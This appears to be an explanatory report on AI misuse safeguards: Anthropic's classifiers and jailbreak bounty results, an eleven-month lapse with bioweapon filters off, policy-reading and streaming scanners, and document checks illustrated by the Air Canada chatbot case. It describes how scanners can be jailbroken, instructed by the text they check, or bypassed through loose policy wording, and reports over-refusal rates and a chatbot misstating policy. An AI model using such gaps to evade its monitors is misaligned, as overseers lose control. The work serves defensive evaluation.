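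The refusal figures of 0.073% in the table and 0.38 points in the 2025 paper come from different versions of a design with separate input and output classifiers. The 0.38 points came from an earlier version, on earlier traffic. For the later paper, Anthropic built a new version with different underlying models and a constitution that covers all four kinds of weapon. The team set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and then measured the 0.073% during its first week on live traffic.

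Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the older 0.38%, so the improvement looks more than sevenfold. The reduction is about a third when compared with the rebuilt version, and the latest system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05% was measured in a *shadow deployment* in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on the results.

A low average refusal rate can still mean much more frequent refusals for a few users. If one request in a hundred concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on those requests, 5% of them would be refused. This example is hypothetical, but the probe's trouble with harmless scientific requests suggests that refusals are very unevenly spread.

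### How strong the evidence of robustness is

On its face, the latest system has less than a third of the older design's vulnerability rate. But the figure rests on a single success. At the older rate, the testers should have found 198,000 × 13/695,000, or about 3.7, serious vulnerabilities. If such successes occur independently, the chance of finding one or none is

e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

A system no better than the old one would do this well about 12% of the time. The older rate is estimated from only 13 cases, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the figure to about 15%. The result suggests an improvement but does not establish one. If there had been one success in about 254,000 attempts, the first calculation would have given a figure below 5%.

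There is somewhat better evidence that judging the answer together with the question helps. The three systems that do this had eight serious vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts combined. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, the newer three would do at least this well compared with the fourth between 4% and 5% of the time.

All these calculations treat attempts as independent, but one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also gave testers the old questions with their marking schemes, which probably made those two systems easier to attack. If so, the results understate how well they resist attack compared with the earlier systems, but nobody has measured by how much.

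The time taken to break each system is no clearer a guide to how they compare. The one success against the latest system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues note is longer than the fastest success against any earlier system. But the average for the two-stage system was 33 hours, and the only universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

Universal jailbreaks are the greater concern. Testers found four for the two-classifier design, one for the exchange classifier and none for the last two systems. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Programme participants had found none in 569,000 attempts on that system, so their failure to find one in 198,000 attempts on its successor is weak evidence that none exists.

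The paper doesn't identify those experts. Anthropic also works with government testers, and its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving them direct access to the classifiers' scores, which lets them see how close each attempt comes to succeeding. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* concludes from the company's August 2026 risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Even a useful bounty programme can therefore give a poor idea of what a skilled team would achieve.

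Anthropic has since added a slower check for misuse of all kinds. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude rate each conversation immediately after it answers, including how urgently a person should review it. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones. These figures measure only agreement with another model. A 1% false positive rate would also be too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the share of traffic that the live classifiers refuse. It is more reasonable for choosing what to review. Since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other checks had missed.

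### Eleven months with the classifiers off

A classifier protects only the traffic it runs on. During the 2025 tests, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues warned that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks and called for thorough end-to-end testing. By then, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for about eight months on part of its traffic.

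Anthropic disclosed this gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14. It affected people who talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers, usually as contractors for outside vendors. About 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations, so reviewers had nothing to look at.

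Anthropic lets some users work without the classifiers. In a description of its safeguards, Anthropic says it vets these users itself, checking whether their organisation is legitimate and how it protects information. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Constantin reports that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models for weaknesses.

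To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. The company found no evidence of worrying misuse in the remaining 62, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

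That is reassuring but not conclusive. Constantin describes a search of every human turn, meaning the contractors' side of each conversation. If Sonnet 5 did not see the answers, the review had the same limitation as the old input classifier. Contractors may have had less reason to disguise requests when no classifier was blocking plain ones, although the model itself was still trained to refuse them.

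Anthropic also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. thezvi agrees that long use is riskier but thinks a single conversation could matter a great deal to someone stuck on one step. Anthropic has nevertheless raised its February estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic discovered the gap only in April 2026, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026). As thezvi reads the risk report, Anthropic's main worry is that there may be other mistakes like it. Neither thezvi nor the security blog explains how Anthropic found the setting or exactly what it changed. But the gap ended in the same month it was discovered, so it went undetected for nearly all of its duration and the fix took at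 most a few weeks.

A smaller incident that April followed the same pattern. Contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. The incident was contained 90 minutes after Anthropic learned of it.

A simple count of flagged exchanges might have revealed the larger gap sooner, though a better classifier would not have. The contractors' traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, working classifiers would have flagged about 200 of those, so even one day with no flags would have been a clear sign of a fault. An alarm for a sudden drop would have missed it, because the classifiers had never run on this traffic and the count had been zero from the start. A regression test would have avoided this problem. Anthropic could have sent a known forbidden request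 through every route to its models once a day and raised an alarm unless the classifiers both blocked and recorded it.

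## Open-weight scanners that read a written policy or check answers as they stream

Anthropic has not released its classifiers, so the pharmacy can't run them on its own assistant. It can instead download an *open-weight* scanner, a model whose learned parameters anyone can copy, run and study. Two design choices affect how much harm such a scanner can prevent during an incident: whether it learned its rules in training or reads them each time it runs, and whether it waits for the whole answer or checks the answer as the assistant writes it.

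### Rules learned in training

Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) trained its scanner Qwen3Guard on about 1.19 million labelled examples covering eight kinds of harmful content, including violence, self-harm, leaked personal data and copyright violations, plus attempts to override the system prompt. None of the category descriptions includes the dose on a medicine's label. The self-harm category covers dangerous activities that could cause serious injury, so it might cover an extreme overdose, but probably not an answer that suggests three tablets when the labelled dose is two.

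Developers also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, *controversial*, between safe and unsafe. Qwen trained a strict and a lenient version of the model and applied this label to examples on which the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The choice makes a large difference to the model's F1 score, which combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of violations caught:

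F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A scanner's score can depend on whose rules the test applies. On Aegis, a public set of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On a set that OpenAI published in 2022, it scored 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode.

Neither mode lets the pharmacy add its own rule. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on DynaBench, a test that uses custom rules. Qwen3Guard's recall was 2.25%, compared with 69% for DynaGuard, a scanner of the same size that reads the rules it applies. The comparison is harsh because Qwen didn't design its scanner for custom rules, but a company with an unusual rule needs a scanner that can apply it.

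Feng and colleagues trained their scanner to read policies using pairs of examples in which the recorded interaction stays the same and only the policy changes, so that the correct verdict changes too. Their mid-sized model was right 89% of the time on their own test set but only 72% on DynaBench, so even a scanner trained to read policies may do much worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Changing a verdict by editing the policy

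OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The smaller one fits on a graphics processor (GPU) with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed. The model takes a policy and a piece of text, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which has to infer the policy from labelled examples. Changing a rule in an ordinary classifier means retraining it, as with Anthropic's classifiers. The open models follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' verdicts.

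OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. Early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens work best. The guide also advises against vague words such as "usually". In an invented and much shorter version, the pharmacy's policy might read:

> *Definition:* The label dose is two tablets every six hours.
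>
> *Violates:* The answer gives a higher dose, or the user asks for one and the answer doesn't refer them to a pharmacist.
>
> *Allowed:* The answer gives the label dose.

Some customers have a prescription for a higher dose, and the scanner blocks the assistant when the assistant reads their prescription back to them. So the team adds a line under "Allowed": "The answer repeats a dose that a doctor has prescribed, even if it is above the label dose." A scanner that followed the text exactly would then change two of these four verdicts.

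| Conversation | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks how much to take and gets the label dose | Allowed | Allowed |
| A customer says she is a nurse and gets three tablets | Violates | Violates |
| The pharmacy's records show a prescription for three tablets, and the answer repeats it | Violates | Allowed |
| A customer merely says that a doctor prescribed three tablets, and the answer repeats it | Violates | Allowed |

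The team wanted the third verdict to change, but the fourth is a new gap that anyone can exploit by mentioning a doctor. The edit needs no retraining, so both the intended change and the gap can take effect within minutes. The team could limit the exception to prescriptions in the pharmacy's records, but it would then have to give the scanner those records.

The policy therefore needs its own regression suite of conversations whose verdicts people have already agreed on. OpenAI suggests running a new or revised policy through the model before rollout to find definitions that are too broad. The suite should also cover rules the team hasn't changed. OpenAI found that each additional policy in the same prompt reduces accuracy slightly, so adding a rule about refunds could make the model less accurate on the one about doses. Each case needs several runs, as in the assistant's own suite.

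The written reasoning can help an engineer find the line that caused a wrong verdict. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

### Accuracy, cost and delay

In OpenAI's main test, scanners had to apply several policies to each text, and a result counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model did this for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the general model that OpenAI turned into the larger scanner scored 32.5%. These figures look low partly because the scoring is strict. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, the larger model would have got about 86% of individual verdicts right, or about 93%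 if there were ten.

On two public test sets of general harms, gpt-oss-safeguard loses its advantage over scanners with fixed categories. Both sizes scored an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 set, and 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries. The largest Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, scored 81.3% on OpenAI's set and 82.8% on ToxicChat in its better mode. Different teams ran these tests with different policies, so the small gaps mean little. The main reason to choose gpt-oss-safeguard is to enforce rules that general categories leave out. Even then, OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

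A scanner that follows written instructions can also follow instructions in the text it checks. The recommended setup puts the policy in the system message and the text to check in the user message. In one of OpenAI's tests, user messages tried to make the model say a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger scanner resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both less often than the general models they came from. OpenAI ran this test in ordinary chat, for which it doesn't recommend these models, so the rates may differ when they scan text. The pharmacy's test suite should still include texts that try to give the scanner instructions. Some security experts told Fortune (2025) that the way OpenAI released the models could create new vulnerabilities and give companies a false sense of security. One plausible danger is that attackers can download the scanner and practise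 on it in private.

OpenAI warns that the model can be slow and expensive but publishes no timings. Two outside measurements of its speed differ by a factor of about 30. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports an average of 13.26 seconds per text for the smaller model, compared with 0.11 seconds for Llama Guard 3 8B, a fixed-category scanner from Meta. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) reports about 0.45 seconds and a tenth of a cent per answer on a single A100 GPU. Differences in the amount of reasoning, policy length and serving software could all contribute to the gap.

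If the pharmacy checked a million answers a day one at a time, it would need about 150 GPUs at the slower speed and about five at the faster one. Checking only the 1% that mention a dose would take two GPUs even at the slower speed. OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews, much like Anthropic's two-stage design. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

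In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies for the same model. Other developers have worked on speed. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a scanner that reasons in its internal activations instead of in writing. At 8 billion parameters, it took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a scanner that writes out its reasoning, and it was slightly more accurate on user requests.

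*Jev-Guard* (October 2026) describes a scanner that judges AI agents' actions against an editable policy. The scanner was about as accurate as a comparison model that generates its verdict as text (93.7% versus 93.4%), and the comparison model's median delay was almost nine times as long. On one harder task with pairs of code functions, the scanner's accuracy was only 50%. If these gains carry over to chat, a scanner with editable rules might become fast enough to check answers as the assistant writes them.

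### Learning when an answer becomes unsafe

Most assistants *stream* their answers, showing each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. A scanner that needs the finished answer must either keep the user waiting or return its result after the user has read everything. Checking partial answers avoids both problems, but the scanner then has to learn at what point an answer becomes unsafe, and most training data has only one label per answer.

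The streaming version of Qwen3Guard judges every token. To find the first unsafe token in a training example, the Qwen team cuts the answer off after each token and has several models write continuations. A token becomes a candidate if at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial. Another model then reads only the text so far and must also classify it as unsafe. The first token to pass both tests marks the boundary, and every token after it is labelled unsafe. In use, the scanner raises an alarm only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so a single one can't stop an answer.

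The version that judges partial text scored about two F1 points lower than the one that reads whole answers. To test timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 answers, and the scanner's first alarm fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. It did worse on 569 examples that also contained a model's written reasoning, raising an alarm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

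StreamGuard tries to raise the alarm before the boundary. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained it to forecast how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For each partial answer, four models write four continuations each, and another scanner gives every completed answer a harm score *h* between 0 and 1. The training target is the average:

*v* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₆) / 16.

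If 12 of the 16 continuations are fully harmful and the rest are harmless, the target is 0.75, even if the text so far contains nothing forbidden.

On the same 813 answers, the largest StreamGuard model raised an alarm by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases, did so later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. On harmless answers in XSTest, which were chosen to resemble unsafe ones, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard 4.6%. But Kavumba and colleagues mention in a footnote that the marked sentence comes first in 91% of the 813 answers, so the test provides little evidence about answers that start well and turn dangerous later.

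In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that checks an answer after each sentence. They argue that a single token carries too little meaning to judge, and that checking only the whole answer is too late. They built a data set of 62,000 full and partial conversations, each labelled for the danger visible so far, and sampled most heavily around the point where an answer first becomes unsafe. New sentences stay in a hidden buffer, and the user sees them only after they pass. While the assistant writes one sentence, SentGuard checks the text up to the end of the previous one.

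Across five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. SentGuard's own team created one of the five. On the other four, the published results average 91% detection for SentGuard and 78% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version, with false positive rates of about 8% for both. This measure counts sentences from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins, so a scanner can get credit for stopping an answer that is still harmless.

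The buffer adds little delay because each check takes about 36 milliseconds and can run while the assistant writes the next chunk. At 40 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write, so only the last check adds to the wait. Pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds to the average test answer, which has 16 chunks. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying stored answers, not by measuring a live service.

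*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) blocks an answer only if two checks find it unsafe. The first is a scanner based on the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard. When it flags a token, the second check predicts the rest of the answer and reasons about whether the whole is safe. For training, the researchers had GPT-4o read partial answers, summarize what might follow and reason about its safety. They discarded summaries that did not fit the real continuation.

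They also used this data to improve the first scanner, but some of what it teaches, such as predicting text, has little to do with safety. If *r* is the change to the scanner's parameters that the reasoning data calls for and *s* is the change that ordinary safety data calls for, they keep only the part of *r* that lies along *s*:

*r*ₛ = (*r* · *s* / |*s*|²) *s*.

With GPT-4o as the assistant, FreoStream cut over-refusal on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests from 28.4% to 7.2%. It also cut the attack success rate on four kinds of adversarial prompt from 17.2% to 12.5%. GPT-5 graded both tests. When Wang and colleagues removed the second check, over-refusal rose to 28.7%, but the attack success rate barely changed. This suggests that the second check accounts for nearly all the reduction in over-refusal, while the improved first scanner accounts for the reduction in successful attacks.

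### A reply that turns unsafe in its third sentence

Suppose the pharmacy has retrained each streaming scanner on its dose rule. A customer says she is a nurse, and the assistant writes this reply in just under a second: "This medicine treats pain and fever. The label dose is two tablets every six hours. As a nurse, you can take four at once. Have them with food." If every scanner works as intended, the customer sees the following.

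| When the scanner checks | What the customer has seen when the answer stops |
|---|---|
| After the full answer, with text shown as it arrives | All four sentences |
| After the full answer, with text held back | Nothing |
| At each token (Qwen3Guard) | Two sentences and "As a nurse, you can take four" |
| At each token, with a forecast (StreamGuard) | Two sentences and perhaps "As a nurse, you can" |
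| At each sentence, with a buffer (SentGuard) | The first two sentences |
| At a token alarm, then again (FreoStream) | The same as for Qwen3Guard if the display pauses for the second check, or possibly everything if it doesn't |

The token scanner reacts fastest once the harm appears, but the customer still gets the dangerous number. Until the assistant writes "four", the sentence could still end with the label dose, and even then the scanner raises an alarm only after a second suspicious token. StreamGuard's test would count this alarm as on time because it comes before the sentence ends. Holding back the last few tokens would help, and a sentence buffer does the same with more text.

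FreoStream's second check can write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, but only about eight tokens of this reply remain. Unless the display pauses, the customer will probably read the whole reply before the verdict arrives.

### Stopping early and cutting off harmless answers

A scanner that stops earlier has less evidence to go on. Let *q* be the chance that the finished answer would be harmful, given the text so far. If letting a harmful answer through costs *H* and cutting off a harmless one costs *C*, stopping is the better choice when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or

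*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a dangerous dose is nine times as bad as an interrupted answer, the scanner should stop an answer when the risk reaches 10%. But nine in ten answers stopped at exactly 10% risk would have been harmless. A higher *H* lowers the threshold and makes these mistakes more common.

Kavumba and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing how they combined the 16 harm scores in training. The average produced the figures above. Using the highest score instead, so that one bad continuation is enough to mark the text as dangerous, raised on-time alarms to 95.1% and false positives on XSTest from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the lowest score cut false positives only slightly, to 4.1%, and reduced on-time alarms to 82.5%. For this scanner, the average is better than the lowest score, but whether the highest is better still depends on how much harm a missed answer could do.

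Checking more often also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, 16 sentence checks would stop about 1.6% of harmless answers and 160 token checks about 15%. The real increase should be smaller because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so their errors tend to occur together. The rule requiring two suspicious tokens reduces it further.

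Interrupting a harmless answer can be dangerous too. Wang and colleagues describe a token scanner that stops an answer at the word "overdose" even though the answer explains how to prevent one. If the pharmacy's assistant began a warning with "Taking four at once can damage your liver", an overly sensitive scanner might cut it off before the customer read why four tablets would be harmful.

None of the false positive rates for these streaming scanners comes from ordinary traffic, where the rates should be far lower. The pharmacy could measure its own rate by running a week-long shadow deployment, like Anthropic's, and having people read a sample of the alarms.

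For now, a policy that staff can edit is hard to combine with checks at every sentence. Even at 0.45 seconds per check, gpt-oss-safeguard takes longer than the assistant does to write a ten-token sentence. The pharmacy could use a small sentence scanner to block answers and have gpt-oss-safeguard review the log. After an incident, the team could write and test a new rule for the log review the same day. Once pharmacists had checked enough of the resulting verdicts, engineers could use them to train the sentence scanner.

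## The Air Canada chatbot and the detection of contradictory answers

A scanner for harmful content will not flag an assistant's polite answer that misstates its company's refund rules. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns one such mistake. It is a small-claims decision by the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal about the price of two flights.

### A question about bereavement fares

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date by filling in a refund form. The words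 "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a policy page on the airline's site, which did not allow requests after travel was complete.

Moffatt bought the ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket on November 16, then applied for the refund on November 17. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February 5, 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

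Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

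Moffatt wanted ordinary information, and nothing about the exchange was adversarial. The chatbot's answer would pass any scanner that looks only for harmful content. Air Canada acknowledged the fault about three months after the chatbot gave that answer, but only three days after receiving the screenshot. The decision does not record when the airline corrected the chatbot or how many other customers received the same advice.

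### Three kinds of inconsistency

The chatbot's answer contradicted one of the operator's documents. An assistant can also contradict something it said earlier, for example by calling a ticket refundable in one message and non-refundable three messages later. Or it can give different answers to customers who ask the same question in different words.

A scanner can check an answer against policy documents if it has the relevant page. It can compare turns using only the conversation, but comparing answers to reworded questions requires extra runs of the assistant. If an assistant gives every customer the same wrong refund rule, its answers never contradict each other, so only the document check can catch the error.

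### Checking the answer against the airline's page

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a document check called HallDetect. A language model first splits the answer into separate claims. The program then cuts the source document into pieces of five sizes, from the whole text down to sixteenths, because the relevant rule may take up one sentence or a whole section. For every claim and every piece, a smaller model estimates the probability that the piece supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts it. The claim's score is

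score = highest support − highest contradiction.

An assistant with thousands of help pages would first have to retrieve the few that concern the question. In the Air Canada case, the page with the governing policy was the one the chatbot had linked to. The check might produce the following results, which use invented probabilities.

| Claim in the answer | Support | Contradiction | Score | Result |
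|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | Supported |
| A customer who has already travelled can apply | 0.04 | 0.90 | −0.86 | Contradicted |
| The deadline is 90 days after the ticket's issue date | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Unsupported |
| The customer applies with the refund form | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Unsupported |

HallDetect flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less, so the second claim is enough. If every score is positive, it combines the *n* scores into

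1 − (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

and flags the answer when the result is above 0.5. Without the false claim, the remaining three would give about 0.85, and HallDetect would still flag the answer. The deadline and the form may be correct, but the passage the tribunal describes doesn't mention them. An operator could reduce needless blocking by stopping only answers with a contradicted claim and logging those with an unsupported one.

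Splitting the answer into claims is the hardest step here, because the chatbot only implied that past travellers qualify, by telling them how to apply. HallDetect copies claims word for word, so it might keep the whole instruction as one claim and mix the false part with the deadline and the form. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) handles this better by telling the model to list everything a sentence takes for granted as a separate claim.

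For rules with firm conditions, a company could translate its policy into formal logic and have a solver program test the assistant's answer against it. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes how to train a small model to do the translation. The solver's check is exact, but errors in the translation can still make the result wrong.

### The tests that follow

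The airline would add the failure to its regression suite, storing the question and the page as it stood that day. The suite might include the following tests.

| Customer's situation | Answer that passes |
|---|---|
| Has returned from a funeral and asks for the discount | The airline does not accept requests after travel |
| Plans to fly tomorrow and claim the discount next month | The same warning, given before the customer pays |
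| Has flown out but not yet back | Depends on a decision by the policy team |
| Is about to book and asks what discounts exist | Explains the bereavement fare without refusing |
| Has returned, and a test copy of the page allows late claims | The customer can apply |

Moffatt was in the third situation when he applied on November 17, a day before the return flight. The policy, as the tribunal reports it, leaves unclear whether a half-finished trip counts as complete, so the airline would have to clarify the rule before anyone could write the test. The last test checks that the assistant's answer follows the policy page. An assistant that has only memorised "no late claims" would fail it, and would also give wrong answers if the airline changed the policy.

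The document check needs its own tests to confirm that it flags the chatbot's original answer and passes the corrected one. The airline should rerun both sets of tests whenever someone edits the page.

### How accurate document checks are

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared several checks on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people marked statements that the supplied documents did not support. About 35% of the answers contained at least one such statement. The paper reports F1 and *AUROC*, the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

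| Check | AUROC | F1 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a small language model directly | 0.661 | 23.9% | 41 ms |
| LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words | 0.864 | 79.2% | 81 ms |
| Probe on a model's activations | 0.894 | 76.3% | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect and the probe together | 0.924 | 82.0% | at least 198 ms |

The probe is a weighted sum of activations, like the one in Anthropic's live classifiers, but the activations come from a second model that reads the documents, the question and the finished answer. The probe therefore works even when a company rents its assistant's model and can't access that model's activations.

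These results probably overstate how well the checks would work for customer service, where a good assistant holds dialogues and makes mistakes in far fewer than 10% of its answers. For the two models with unsupported content in only about 10% of their answers, the probe's F1 fell to about 40%, and the combination's to between 56% and 58%. In a separate set of dialogues, the probes' AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.80.

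Splitting answers into claims catches more mistakes but raises more false alarms. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked RAGTruth answers claim by claim. It caught about 92% of the bad answers, but only 53% of the answers it flagged were bad. Given how common bad answers are in RAGTruth, it must have flagged roughly 40% of the good ones. With the same error rates on a live service where 1% of answers were bad, only about 2% of the answers it flagged would be bad.

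Oukelmoun and colleagues found the same trade-off in news summaries. Their comparison model, which judged each summary as a whole, caught 52% of the bad ones, and 83% of the summaries it flagged were in fact bad. HallDetect caught at least 96%, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were bad. For summaries of conversations, that figure fell to 21% to 22%. Blocking every answer that such a check flags would make the assistant nearly useless, though the claim-by-claim results could still help a reviewer find the doubtful sentence.

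### Missing pages and added delay

Many checking models can read only a limited amount of text. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 337 answers about documents that averaged 17,500 tokens, with unsupported statements planted in half of the answers. A check that could read at most 8,000 tokens had to truncate 95% of the examples and caught 6% of the unsupported content. The paper's own check, which read the full documents, caught 55%.

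Retrieval can cause the same problem with short documents. If the airline's search returns a general page about refunds but not the one about bereavement, the chatbot may give a wrong answer and the check may find nothing that contradicts it. The check should therefore run its own search for each claim in the answer. Searching for "Customers who have already travelled can apply" is more likely to retrieve the right rule than searching for a vague question about discounts.

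Speed is less of a problem for specialised checkers. The one by Liu and colleagues handled about 15 documents a second, each 24,000 tokens long. HallDetect makes up to 31 comparisons per claim, or up to 124 for the Air Canada answer, and its developers have not measured the delay this causes. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a company assistant that extracts the supporting passages and then writes its answer from them alone. This method raised the average response time from about 10 seconds to 12.

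### When the documents are wrong

As Oukelmoun and colleagues point out, a document check measures whether an answer agrees with the supplied text, which may be false. If Air Canada had changed its policy but left an old page online, a check against that page could pass an outdated answer and flag a correct one. RAGTruth and the long-document test both treat the supplied documents as correct, so their error rates do not include mistakes caused by false or outdated documents.

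Conflicting documents cause a different failure. Suppose an old page lets customers apply after travel and a new one forbids it. The claim that past travellers can apply might get 0.93 for support from the old page and 0.95 for contradiction from the new one, a score of −0.02. The opposite claim would score 0.02. HallDetect would flag an answer consisting of either claim, so the customer would get no answer. The airline could find such conflicts by testing a claim and its opposite. When both fail, it could send the pages to their owners.

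The operator also has to decide which document governs. Air Canada told the Civil Resolution Tribunal that its tariff, the contract behind its tickets, protected it from liability, but it never supplied the relevant part. An operator could give each policy page an owner and an effective date, keep expired pages out of the search, and state which source takes precedence. It can't expect customers to work out which source is correct. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

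### Plausible wording

The chatbot's answer used the right vocabulary and linked to the right page, so a hurried grader could easily have passed it. Checking for matching words would not help much. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that models enter when they use software tools and found that 51% to 57% of the invented values also appeared somewhere in the conversation. A chatbot can likewise take "90 days" from a rule about lost luggage and apply it to a refund.

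Asking a model to judge the whole answer can fail too. In the comparison by Rathmayr and colleagues, the small model scored badly because it almost never reported unsupported content. They tried only one prompt, and a larger model or better instructions might do much better.

Human graders make similar mistakes. Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students relabel 227 turns from existing test sets, this time claim by claim. The students disagreed with the original label for 26% of the turns, and in most of those cases they found something unverifiable that earlier graders had passed. Some of the difference came from how the two groups treated opinions, but 34 turns contained a factual claim that the document contradicted or did not support. When the airline calibrates its grader, it should include pairs of answers that differ only in a detail such as "before you travel" and "after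 you travel".

### Comparing an answer with earlier turns

VISTA also checks each new claim against a running list of claims from earlier in the conversation. It adds a claim to the list if the document or an earlier entry supports it, or if the claim is an opinion. It leaves out claims it could not verify.

That rule creates a gap for customer service. Suppose the chatbot says claims after travel are allowed, and two messages later says they aren't. The first answer contradicts the page, so VISTA flags it but does not add it to the list. If the customer saw that answer anyway, the second one passes and nobody tells the customer that the instructions have changed. A live version should keep a record of everything the assistant has told the customer, true or not.

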